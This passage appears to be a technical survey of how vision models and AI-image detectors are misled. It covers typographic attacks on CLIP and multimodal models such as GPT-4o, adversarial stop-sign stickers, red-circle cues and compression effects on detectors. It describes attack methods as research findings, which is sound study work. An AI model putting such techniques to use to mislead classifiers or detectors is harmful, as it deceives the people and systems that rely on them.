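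| Crop the mark out | The score for the reported category falls sharply | The crop also removes context and enlarges the subject |
| Add the mark to images of another category | The report changes to the category linked with the mark | The mark hides part of the subject |
| Show the mark alone on a plain background | The classifier reports the linked category | Plain backgrounds may be unlike any training image |

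A control image can rule out many of these alternative explanations. Suppose covering a tag lowers a "horse" score from 0.90 to 0.40, while covering an equally large patch of grass lowers it only to 0.88. Most of the fall is then probably due to the tag itself, not to hiding part of the picture. For an added mark, the control could be a plain patch of the same size and colour in the same place.

Covering a mark can also fail to reveal a shortcut. If a photograph contains both a horse and a tag, and either is enough for the classifier to report "horse", covering the tag does not change the report. Adding the tag to pictures of cars would still reveal the problem. Running both tests on many images is therefore best, since one example like the Ferrari does not show how often the error occurs.

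### Words that a model reads

A source tag can only push a classifier towards the category it accompanied in training, but a written word can push a model towards whatever the word names. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues described this typographic effect in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers, a, and each possible label into another list, b. It then reports the label with the greatest similarity:

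similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, so a network trained to match pictures with captions may learn to treat a written word as evidence of the thing it names. In one example, a photograph of a clock beside a note with the word "taxi" matched "taxi" with a probability of 87.6%.

That example comes from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), which measured the effect on 1,162 photographs. Each shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase handwritten on it. For comparison, the researchers made a second version of each photograph by covering the writing with the note's colour, leaving the note blank. In a third version, they put the word back digitally. Every model had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often some of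 the models chose the object.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
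| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The first two rows are networks that match images with labels, and the rest are multimodal models. CLIP labelled about two thirds of the photographs with the written word. Across 99 such networks, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and digital words by 36. Handwritten words lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 2.7 points, or about 31 photographs, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 8.2 points, or about 95.

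Both LLaVA models use the CLIP network in the first row to process images. LLaVA was right far more often with the larger language model than with the smaller one, so the language model seems able to correct some of the errors. Larger models also did better on tests of reading text in images, which suggests that a model can read a word without confusing it with the object. But larger models were not always more accurate. Gemma 3 was less accurate with 12 billion parameters than with 4 billion, and Llama 3.2 with 90 billion was less accurate than LLaVA with 34 billion.

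Training data also affects how often added text causes errors. Westerhoff and colleagues compared copies of one CLIP design trained on ten different datasets, and their accuracy on images with handwritten notes ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. Larger notes caused more errors on average.

Digital words are much easier to test than handwritten ones, and the researchers consider them a good substitute. The multimodal models' average accuracy supports this, but the match is weaker for individual images. On average, these models gave different answers to the digital and handwritten versions of about 220 of the 1,162 photographs (19%).

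The test probably makes errors more likely than an open question would, because the prompt offers the misleading word as one of only two answers. It also covers only English. The newest models tested date from 2025, so later models need new tests. A tester should also decide beforehand whether the text is part of the correct answer. For example, the word "bleach" on a bottle may be the best evidence of what is inside, but the word "taxi" on a note beside a clock is irrelevant to identifying the clock.

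### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested patterns designed to keep misleading a classifier as the camera moves. They put black and white stickers on a real American stop sign and photographed it from various distances and angles. They also photographed the sign without stickers from each position and counted an error only if the classifier had recognised the unaltered sign from that position.

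One classifier, which recognised 17 types of American sign, reported "speed limit 45" in all of the stationary tests with stickers resembling abstract art and in 66.7% of those with stickers resembling graffiti. The researchers then filmed the abstract version from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. They checked every tenth frame, and the classifier reported "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of them. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, reported "speed limit 80" in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames from the car.

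These rates depend on favourable conditions. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and had full access to their weights. They also cropped each image by hand so that the sign appeared in the expected position. With partly random crops, the first classifier reported the wrong sign they had chosen only 70% of the time, and the second only 60%. The classifiers still reported some wrong sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

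Stickers also cause errors on objects other than road signs. A single sticker made Inception-v3, a standard photograph classifier, report a microwave as a phone in 90% of the tests. Another made it report a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71.4% of the tests and as some other wrong object in the rest.

### Tests on commercial cars

A car's sign-recognition system has to find a sign in a wider scene and select what to show the driver, so errors in a classifier tested on its own do not prove that the whole system will fail. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled one commercial system in real driving conditions. Later tests on several cars found that such results do not transfer reliably between systems.

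Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from major brands in the United States. They recreated three published types of sticker intended to stop a system from detecting a sign, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. Since they had no access to the cars' software, they computed the sticker patterns on two publicly available networks. With stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs, this gave 30 combinations of car, sign, sticker type and network.

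In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers never worked. The other two combinations worked in all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. Overall, the success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for patterns moved from one network to another. One of the three methods had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but worked on none of these four.

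With only three runs per combination, chance could easily affect the results. A sticker that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs in about 6% of such tests. The researchers also drove at only 5 miles per hour, on an empty rooftop car park in bright sunshine. The result is good evidence that the published stickers do not work on cars in general, but it doesn't show that any particular car is safe from them.

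Part of the explanation may be that many cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. With such a memory, a sticker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the sticker works 90% of the time at each, independently of the others, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is:

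0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Neighbouring video frames look alike, so the moments are not independent and the true chance is probably higher. Memory has the opposite effect on a false sign, because a single detection is enough. If the car has a 10% chance of detecting the false sign at each of the ten moments, its chance of detecting it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attack methods fell from the published figures of about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the network. Yet memory cannot explain all of the failed attacks on real cars, because the car without memory also detected the stop sign in every test, and the car that missed stop signs had memory.

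### Circles and arrows that direct a model

Some marks make a model more useful. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, found that drawing a red circle around part of a picture makes CLIP's output depend more on that part. In one test, they used it to match the names of body parts with marked locations in photographs of birds. It matched 25.5% of the names correctly when given a separate crop around each location, and 58.2% when given the full picture with red circles. Guessing would match 8.2%. A circle probably works better than a crop because the rest of the bird stays visible.

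A simpler version of the same test compared different marks. Averaged over several sizes and colours, circles gave 33.5% correct matches, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%. For circles, red was the best colour at 36.4% and yellow the worst at 32.4%. This difference was smaller than the typical variation between circle sizes, so colour matters less than shape.

CLIP probably learned to use circles from pictures that people had annotated. The researchers searched about 6 million images from a collection that overlaps with CLIP's training data and found 70 with drawn annotations, or roughly 1 in 100,000. Larger networks made much better use of the marks than smaller ones. A cue can therefore affect a large network even if it is so rare in the training images that a tester who looks through a few thousand of them may never see it.

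The same red circle can also make a model more likely to give people criminal labels. Shtedritski and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP on 1,352 cropped photographs of people, with a choice of positive, neutral and criminal labels such as "honest person", "person" and "thief". In the version used for the bird test, the circle raised the share of criminal labels from 29.8% to 47.9%. In another, the share rose from 23.9% to 56.0%. One older design gave fewer criminal labels to computer-generated faces when they were circled, but slightly more to circled photographs. The researchers suspect that the training data included news pictures with circles around suspects or missing people. Circling a face to show a model which person a question is about may therefore also change the answer.

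These experiments cover only some of the marks that people add to pictures. Shtedritski and colleagues tested arrows, squares and crosses as pointers, but used only circles when they measured the effect on labels for people. Westerhoff and colleagues tested words and short phrases on notes, not full captions. The closest thing to a company logo in any of the experiments was the source tags in the horse photographs. All the experiments used content classifiers, so their error rates do not apply to an origin detector that receives a screenshot with a caption or app buttons around the picture.

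## What compression and resizing do to detectors of AI-generated images

Compression, resizing and blur can make an origin detector miss generated images, flag genuine photographs, or both. The content classifiers described earlier still worked at JPEG quality as low as 25, but some origin detectors fail at 65 or 75. Many origin detectors rely on traces left by the image generator, and ordinary processing weakens those traces.

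### How a generator leaves a trace

Stable Diffusion and many other generators are latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed internal code instead of pixels. The model starts with random noise, removes the noise step by step, and passes the finished code to a decoder, which turns it into a picture. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, and the other half, the encoder, turns pictures into code.

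In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the code has four numbers for every block of 8 × 8 pixels. A 512 × 512 picture has 786,432 pixel values but only 16,384 numbers in its code, so the decoder has to produce 48 pixel values for each number. It enlarges the code in stages, using the same weights across the whole picture. As a result, neighbouring pixels are related in slightly different ways from those in a photograph, and these faint regularities are a generation trace.

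The trace also means that putting a generated image through the autoencoder again changes it very little, though not by exactly zero, because the image already came out of the decoder. A photograph changes more, since nothing has made its pixels fit what the decoder can produce. Similarly, rounding 47 to the nearest ten changes it by 3, but rounding the resulting 50 again changes nothing.

Pandey turned this into a score that needs no training on generated images. A program copies the central part of an image with an autoencoder, then passes the original and the copy to DINOv3, a large pretrained network. DINOv3 converts them into two lists of numbers, a and b, and the program compares the lists:

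score = −log(1 − cos(a, b))

Here, cos(a, b) is the similarity measure CLIP uses to match pictures with labels. A similarity of 0.99 gives a score of 4.6 and 0.97 gives 3.5, so a higher score means the image changed less and is more likely to be generated.

On GenImage, the score had an AUROC of 0.78 when Pandey took the lists from a middle layer of DINOv3, but only 0.52 at the final layer, where most of the difference between an image and its copy has disappeared. Results also varied by generator, as the explanation predicts. At the middle layer, the AUROC was 0.89 for generators that use Stable Diffusion's first autoencoder and 0.47, about chance, for BigGAN, which has no autoencoder.

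### Each decoder leaves its own trace

The score works best with the exact decoder that produced the image. Pandey tested this on Synthbuster, the nine-generator collection from the size-matching experiment described earlier, using 200 uncompressed generated images and 200 genuine photographs for each generator. The table gives recall at a 5% false positive rate, with the generator's own decoder and with a near-identical one. Results are again given for two versions of the photographs, shrunk or cropped to the size of the generated images.

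| Generator | Exact decoder, photos shrunk | Near-identical decoder, photos shrunk | Exact decoder, photos cropped | Near-identical decoder, photos cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5% | 21.0% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0% | 26.0% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0% | 16.0% | 94.5% | 42.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 7.0% | 100% | 30.5% |

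The last row needs some caution because Pandey's original prediction for Stable Diffusion XL failed. The planned test used one version of the model's autoencoder and detected only 7% of the images. After seeing that result, Pandey found a second version in the official files, with weights that differ by at most 0.042, and the test with this version detected all of the images. Although Pandey found the second version after the first test, a jump from 7% to 100% is far too large to be chance.

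This precision limits the method because an operator has to know which decoder a generator uses, and companies do not always publish that. The operator also cannot identify the decoder from high recall, because an unrelated autoencoder caught 81% of the Stable Diffusion 2 images when the photographs were cropped. None of the autoencoders tested caught more than 37% of the fakes in Chameleon, the collection of web images.

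Compression also weakens the match. Pandey saved every image in GenImage at JPEG quality 95. The exact decoder then caught 66% of the images from three generators, and a near-identical version of it caught 52%.

### Detectors that use broad features

Other detectors depend less on such traces. *RA-Det* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes artifact-driven detectors, which look for statistical marks of the generating software, from representation-driven ones, which start with the general-purpose features of a large pretrained network. For example, UnivFD adds a simple classifier to CLIP, and SimLBR, the detector trained on 162,000 generated images, adds a small network to the final layer of DINOv3.

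These pretrained features mainly describe a picture's subject and overall appearance, which compression barely changes. But that focus is also a weakness, because the added classifier may learn which subjects or styles were more common among the fakes in its training set.

Detectors that use a large pretrained network can belong to either group. Pandey also trained two detectors that use DINOv3's middle layers, where the autoencoder trace is clearest. Their training set contained 5,000 photographs labelled "real" and autoencoder copies of the same photographs labelled "fake", but no generated images. The single-image detector analyses only the image, while the paired detector also compares it with a new autoencoder copy.

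Even these two do not rely on the autoencoder trace alone. DALL·E 2 has no autoencoder, yet the single-image detector caught 93.7% of its pictures when Pandey used shrunken photographs for comparison and 78.3% when Pandey used cropped ones.

### How processing weakens the trace

The rounding step in JPEG compression removes more of the trace at lower quality settings. Under the usual scaling rule, a divisor of 50 at quality 50 becomes 5 at quality 95 and 25 at quality 75. If a fine pattern in the trace has a strength of 10, it survives at quality 95, where 10 / 5 = 2, but is lost at quality 75, where 10 / 25 = 0.4, which rounds to 0. Resizing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of several neighbours, so the pixels of a strongly resized image are no longer those the decoder produced.

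Pandey measured the effect on 450 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wukong and Midjourney. For each kind of processing, Pandey set a new threshold using genuine photographs processed the same way, which kept the false-positive rate at about 5%. Before processing, the paired detector identified 97.4% of the generated images and SimLBR identified 90.0%.

Shrinking the images to three quarters of their size lowered the paired detector's score by only 2.7 points. Shrinking them and then saving them at JPEG quality 75 lowered it by 19.0 points, and the single-image detector's by 22.5. Enlarging the images by half lowered the paired detector's score by 24.5 points but the single-image detector's by only 2.2, so the same change can affect two detectors with the same training photographs very differently. SimLBR caught between 87.3% and 91.8% of the generated images under every condition.

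The images in Chameleon show a similar pattern. Generators usually produce images whose sides are multiples of 64 pixels, so a side that is not a multiple of 8 suggests that somebody resized the image. The paired detector caught 75% of the fakes whose sides were both multiples of 64, but only 42% of those that were probably resized. SimLBR caught 87% of the first group and 83% of the second. The groups may also differ in subject or generator, so resizing may not explain the whole gap.

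A detector's own resizing step can also remove the trace. When Pandey shrank Midjourney's 1024-pixel images to 256 × 256 before copying them, the AUROC of the training-free score fell from 0.99 to 0.73. Stable Diffusion's 512-pixel images needed less shrinking, and the AUROC on them fell by no more than 0.03.

### Missed fakes and false alarms

When a detector's threshold is fixed, processing can weaken the trace of generation and let generated images pass, but it can also make genuine photographs look generated. Pandey measured both effects by applying a mild blur to images from GenImage and keeping the thresholds that allowed 5% false positives on unblurred photographs.

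| Detector | Generated images caught, unblurred | Generated images caught, blurred | Genuine photographs flagged, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-image | 87.9% | 61.1% | 5.0% |
| Paired | 78.1% | 55.6% | 4.0% |
| SimLBR | 85.8% | 77.7% | 4.2% |

Blur made all three detectors miss more generated images but did not raise their false-positive rates above 5%. The single-image detector lost 26.8 points of recall, compared with 8.1 for SimLBR.

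AEROBLADE, an earlier detector, made the opposite error. It flagged 48.0% of the blurred genuine photographs as generated, even though it caught only 56.8% of the unblurred generated images. It also measures how much an image changes during an autoencoder round trip, but it compares fine visual detail and does not use DINOv3. A blurred photograph has little fine detail for the autoencoder to lose, so it changes little and AEROBLADE classifies it as generated.

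Pandey's detectors avoided these false alarms because their training set included blurred photographs labelled "real". When trained without these photographs, the single-image detector flagged 29.8% of blurred genuine photographs instead of 5.0%, but its recall on unblurred fakes rose from 87.5% to 92.8%.

Saving images at JPEG quality 75 raised the false-positive rates of Pandey's detectors to about three to four times the intended 5%, whereas blur mainly caused the same detectors to miss fakes. Testing a detector on one kind of processing therefore does not predict even whether another kind will cause more false positives or more missed fakes.

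### Different detectors, different curves

*Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five detectors under the same changes. The test used 20 sets of fully generated images, with matching genuine ones, from the AIGIBench collection. It applied one kind of processing at a time and kept each detector's threshold fixed. The table shows balanced accuracy, where random guessing scores 50%. CuRe is the detector the paper introduces.

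| Detector | Unprocessed | JPEG 70 | JPEG 30 | Half size | 1.5 times the size | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 74.5% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 64.7% | 63.1% | 68.3% | 63.9% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% | 75.4% | 86.9% | 70.0% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% | 92.7% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 90.4% |

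GAPL and CuRe score almost the same on unprocessed images but differ by 15.7 points at JPEG quality 30. Shrinking images to half their size lowers DDA's score by almost 10 points but slightly raises GAPL's. Enlarging them slightly raises DDA's score and lowers GAPL's by more than 5 points, so a test of resizing should include both shrinking and enlarging.

The effect also depends on the strength of the change. A slight blur raised DRCT's balanced accuracy from 73.4% to 78.0%, but the strongest blur lowered it to 63.9%.

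At quality 30, compression removes about 40% of the advantage over guessing for both UnivFD and GAPL. UnivFD's advantage falls from 24.7 to 14.8 points, and GAPL's from 41.3 to 24.7. UnivFD loses fewer points because it started with a smaller advantage. DDA loses 41% of its advantage and DRCT 37%, but CuRe loses only 6%. UnivFD's broad features therefore gave it no special protection against strong compression in this test, although blur hardly affected it.

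Balanced accuracy does not show which kind of error increased. GAPL's 74.7% could mean that it missed 45.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine photographs, or that it missed 5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 45.6% of the genuine photographs. The paper does not report the two rates separately for processed images.

CuRe's training may explain its stability. In the first stage, software blends a genuine image with a generated one, pixel by pixel, and the network estimates the share α that came from the generated image:

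blend = (1 − α) × genuine + α × generated

A blend with α = 0.3 is 30% generated, so the network has to estimate the generated share instead of choosing between two labels. In the second stage, the program keeps the 128 of the network's 1,024 output dimensions that respond strongly to a change from genuine to generated but weakly to a change of subject. It then trains a simple classifier on them.

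On unprocessed images, this method averaged 92.6% over five training runs, compared with 80.2% for the same pretrained network trained on ordinary "real" and "fake" labels. The compression test did not include that simpler version, so the pretrained network, the blending and the choice of dimensions could each explain the flat curve. CuRe's developers ran the comparison themselves, using published versions of DRCT, DDA and GAPL trained on different data.

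### Posters, receipts and screenshots

Compression can make a detector fail almost completely on pictures that consist mainly of text. For *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,986 genuine posters, charts, receipts, tables and screenshots, and made 6,109 similar ones with OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-2. They tested five existing detectors without retraining them.

Of the five detectors, only NPR, which looks for relationships between neighbouring pixels, did well. It caught 81.2% of the generated images and flagged 3.2% of the genuine ones. The other four caught between 7.9% and 16.7% of the generated images. After compression at JPEG quality 65, NPR caught almost none of the generated images in any of the six categories. For tables, it had caught almost none even before compression.

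One possible explanation is that compression destroyed the trace, although a strong blur, which also removes fine detail, hardly changed NPR's recall or overall accuracy. Another is the difference in file format. The generated images were PNG files, while some of the genuine ones, including screenshots and commercial posters, were JPEG files. If NPR treats the marks of JPEG compression as a sign of a genuine image, compressing a fake would make it look genuine even if part of the trace survived.

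NPR misses almost all of these fakes after compression, but the result does not show why. Testing genuine images that have never been JPEG-compressed would help to separate the two explanations, as it did for the detectors trained on GenImage. Wang and colleagues did not run this test, and they reported no false-positive rate for the compressed images.

They also asked Qwen3.5-27B, a multimodal model, whether each image was real or generated. It labeled 59.2% of the generated images and 10.4% of the real ones as generated. They tested only NPR on processed images, so their results don't show whether compression affects the multimodal model similarly.

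### Training on processed images

One remedy is to compress and resize the training images so that a detector learns to ignore the effects. Pandey tried this with random JPEG qualities from 60 to 90 and random resizing to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original size. The paired detector's recall rose from 72.9% to 85.3% on images enlarged to 1.5 times their original size, and from 78.4% to 83.3% on images that were shrunk and then compressed.

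These gains did not carry over to web images. On Chameleon, recall was 48.1% with the new training and 49.2% without it. Among fakes that appeared not to have been resized, recall fell from 75% to 58%. At a fixed threshold, the new training also increased the share of genuine photographs wrongly flagged as fake, from 6.4% to 11.2% for photographs shrunk to half size and from 7.0% to 12.8% for those enlarged by half. Pictures on the web may have been processed by several programs, in an order that the training did not cover.

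### Matched training pairs

Another approach is to train a detector on real and fake images that differ only in the trace the generator leaves. AlignedForensics, a detector that Pandey describes, uses autoencoder copies of photographs as its fakes. Each copy shows the same scene at the same size as the original, so the detector can't learn to tell them apart by subject or size. DDA also makes the finest detail in the two images more alike.

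But compression can still become a shortcut. *Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) examined a detector trained on such pairs, in which many of the genuine photographs had been compressed as WEBP, a common web format. The autoencoder copies lacked the marks of that compression, so the detector learned to associate those marks with genuine images. To check this, Rajan and Lee trained detectors with and without the WEBP photographs. When they compressed only the fakes in the test set, the detector trained with WEBP photographs got much worse, and removing those photographs from training reduced the problem.

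Developers can prevent this shortcut by compressing both images in a pair after making the copy. Pandey did so, saving each photograph, its copy and its blurred version at the same randomly chosen JPEG quality. This removes compression as a clue to the label but does not strengthen the trace. Pandey's detectors still lost 19 points or more after the images were resized and saved again.

### Ignoring signs of a genuine image

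Developers often do not know what processing their training photographs have been through. Rajan and Lee therefore proposed a method that does not require this information. In the detectors they studied, the last layer multiplies each feature h by a weight w, then adds a constant b:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The features are never negative, so a positive weight makes an image look more generated and a negative weight makes it look more genuine. Rajan and Lee retrained only the layer containing these weights and set any negative ones to zero after each step, so that the detector could use only signs that an image was generated.

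In an invented example, a generated image has a trace of strength 2 with a weight of 1.5, and b is −1.5. Then z = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the score is 0.82. WEBP compression weakens the trace to 1.8 but adds a compression feature of strength 3 with a weight of −1.2. Now z = 2.7 − 3.6 − 1.5 = −2.4, and the score falls to 0.08. If the negative weight is set to zero, z is 1.2 and the compressed image's score is 0.77, which is still above a threshold of 0.5.

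In their tests, the retrained detectors were much less sensitive to WEBP compression. One detector had been more likely to label images genuine after they were shrunk, and retraining reduced that tendency too. The same detector also became better at recognising images from FLUX, a newer latent diffusion model. Its average precision, which measures how well the scores rank fakes above genuine images, rose from 57.3% to 99.3%. Guessing would give about 33%. When the test also included compressed, resized and recoloured fakes, average precision rose from 74.6% to 94.2%.

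Average precision uses no fixed threshold, so these figures do not show how many fakes a deployed detector would miss or how many genuine photographs it would flag. The method also mainly addresses missed fakes. Rajan and Lee found that enlarging 500 genuine photographs still raised the photographs' scores for being fake. The detector had learned to treat enlargement as a sign of generation and gave it a positive weight, which removing negative weights cannot correct.

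### Combining detectors

Detectors that make different errors can compensate for each other. Pandey combined the paired detector with SimLBR by expressing each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for genuine photographs, then adding the two. The table compares SimLBR alone with the combination, at thresholds that allow 5% false positives on unblurred photographs. The Synthbuster figures use shrunken photographs.

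| Images | Generated images caught, SimLBR | Generated images caught, combined | Blurred genuine photographs flagged, SimLBR | Blurred genuine photographs flagged, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 85.3% | 91.5% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Chameleon | 84.0% | 87.1% | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Synthbuster | 80.3% | 91.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The combination caught more fakes in every collection without flagging more blurred photographs. The benefit depended on which detector was added to SimLBR. When Pandey instead added one based on DINOv3's final layer, the result was 6.3 points lower on GenImage and 3.9 points lower on Chameleon. On the version of Chameleon in which Pandey had resized and recompressed every fake, SimLBR with the paired detector still caught 3.0 points more than SimLBR alone.

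Some detectors combine both kinds of evidence. According to *FAIR* (Haque, Murshed and colleagues, 2026), AIDE uses CLIP's features together with measurements of fine patterns.

Combining two detectors can also work less well than using the better one alone. On pictures from GLIDE, a generator without an autoencoder, SimLBR alone detected 74.9% and the combination only 62.8%, because the other detector recognised few of them and lowered the total score.

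## Photographing a print or a screen

Re-capture usually harms content classifiers less than origin detectors. Eight chest X-ray classifiers were only slightly less accurate on phone photographs of a monitor than on the original files. But some origin detectors that caught about 90% of generated images caught almost none after re-capture.

### From the original to the new file

Suppose someone displays a picture on a laptop and photographs it with a phone. The screen forms each pixel from red, green and blue elements. Their light mixes with reflections from the room and passes through the phone's lens, which blurs the image slightly. Each pixel on a typical phone sensor sits behind a coloured filter and records only red, green or blue, so software estimates the two missing colours from nearby pixels. The phone then reduces noise, sharpens edges, adjusts the colours and saves a JPEG.

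| Step | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Detail finer than the printer can reproduce | A pattern of ink dots |
| Display on a screen | Detail lost if software shrinks the picture to fit | A grid of coloured elements |
| Lighting | Detail hidden by glare or shadow | Uneven brightness and a colour cast |
| Angle | Detail on the side farther from the camera | Slanted edges, and newly calculated pixels if software straightens them |
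| Lens | Fine detail, through blur | Slight distortion of shapes |
| Sensor | Detail finer than its pixels | Random noise and sometimes moiré |
| Phone software | Faint texture that resembles noise | Bright or dark outlines from sharpening |
| JPEG | Fine patterns that round to zero | Faint edges between 8 × 8 blocks |

Moiré is a set of wavy bands that appear when one fine grid samples another. It is a form of aliasing, the effect that makes some networks sensitive to one-pixel shifts. If the screen's grid repeats every p sensor pixels, and p is slightly more than 1, the bands repeat every:

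p / (p − 1) sensor pixels

When p is 1.1, the bands are 11 pixels apart. If the person moves back a little and p falls to 1.02, the spacing grows to 51 pixels. Two photographs of the same screen can therefore have quite different patterns, so a tester needs to take photographs from several distances and angles to measure the effect.

*Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026), which describes a classifier for re-captured images, gives this explanation of moiré. Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020), in *CheXphoto*, instead attribute moiré to a mismatch between the camera's shutter and the screen's refresh rate. Such a mismatch can cause dark bands across a photographed screen, but it cannot explain moiré in photographs of printed dots, which do not refresh.

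A screenshot copies the pixel values that the computer sends to the screen, so it has none of the moiré, glare or camera noise that photographing a screen can add. The picture may still change, because the program displaying it may have resized it and the screenshot may include buttons, captions or borders. A screenshot is therefore closer to ordinary image processing with added marks than to a photograph of a screen.

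There is little evidence on how screenshots affect origin detectors. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Diffusion Snap-Back Reconstruction* (2025) tested a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how well a generative model restores it. Its AUROC was 0.833 on the original images and 0.767 on screenshots. The test had only 24 images, and WebP compression raised the AUROC to 0.867, so chance could explain both changes.

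### Perturbed images on paper

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations still cause errors after an image is printed and photographed. They computed the perturbations for Inception v3, printed unaltered and perturbed pictures on the same sheets, and photographed the sheets with a phone. Software used square codes in the corners to find and straighten each picture before the network classified it. They discarded any photograph in which the software could not find all four codes, which removed at most 10% of the pictures in any experiment.

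They measured the result with a destruction rate:

destruction rate = pictures restored / pictures misled

The destruction rate covers only pictures that the network classified correctly in the original and incorrectly in the perturbed copy. It is the share of those perturbed copies that the network classified correctly after they were photographed. If there are 50 such copies and the network classifies the photographs of 20 correctly, the destruction rate is 40%.

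The researchers compared three ways of computing perturbations. One takes a single step, another takes many small steps, and the third takes many small steps towards the category that the network considers least likely. Each experiment started with 102 pictures, chosen either at random or because the network was right about the original and wrong about the perturbed copy, with at least 80% confidence. The table gives the destruction rates.

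| Budget | One step, random | One step, selected | Many steps, random | Many steps, selected | Least likely, random | Least likely, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Perturbations with larger budgets generally survived better, and one-step perturbations survived best. Each rate for random pictures is based on fewer than 85 pictures that misled the classifier, so small differences, such as the rise from 82.1% to 90.3%, mean little.

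The method that reduced accuracy most on the digital files was the least effective once the pictures were printed and photographed. At a budget of 16, perturbations aimed at the least likely category reduced accuracy on random pictures to 1.0%, but accuracy rose to 60.0% when the prints were photographed. With one-step perturbations, accuracy was 36.3% before printing and 36.4% after photographing. Some misclassified pictures were classified correctly again in that experiment too, but about as many others became wrong. Testing only the digital files would therefore have ranked the methods in the wrong order for photographed prints.

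Unexpectedly, selecting pictures that the classifier got wrong with high confidence made one-step perturbations more durable but many-step perturbations less durable. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step methods reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values, which photographing the picture easily disturbs.

Photographing the pictures caused errors even when they had not been perturbed. Across the 12 experiments with random pictures, accuracy on the unaltered ones fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. Researchers who photographed only perturbed pictures could wrongly attribute some of these errors to the perturbation.

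To find out which steps mattered, the researchers applied several changes separately to 1,000 digital pictures with a budget of 16. Changes in brightness and contrast had destruction rates below 5% for the one-step and ordinary many-step methods, and below 20% for the least-likely method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression had much higher rates, reaching 80% to 90% for the many-step methods. This fits the idea that re-capture restores correct reports mainly by disturbing fine detail, but the researchers did not test tilt or the printer's dots separately, so the experiment does not explain the whole effect.

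They also showed some of the prints to a phone app that used a different network. The app misclassified perturbed pictures that it had recognised without the perturbation, but the researchers gave no error rate for this demonstration.

### Perturbations designed for many views

Kurakin and colleagues did not try to make their perturbations survive being photographed, so their results are a lower limit on what is possible. In 2017, Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that perturbations survive better if the computation accounts for many viewing conditions. One of their examples was a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier reported as a rifle from most angles.

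An invented example shows why this works. Suppose one pattern lowers z by 6 when every pixel is exactly in place, but has no effect in nine other views that involve blur, tilt or different lighting. It lowers z by an average of 0.6 over the ten views. Another pattern lowers z by only 2, but in all ten. A search that considers only the digital file would choose the first pattern, while a search for the largest average drop would choose the second. Patterns that work in many views cannot depend on exact pixel values, so they tend to be coarser and easier to see. The road-sign stickers described earlier follow the same principle.

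A classifier that withstands ordinary printed perturbations may still fail on ones designed to be photographed. But no design works from every view, and the published stickers mostly did not work on commercial cars.

### Phone photographs of chest X-rays

Doctors in many clinics photograph X-rays with a phone and send the pictures to colleagues. If an X-ray exists only on film, photographing it may be the only way to use a classifier on it.

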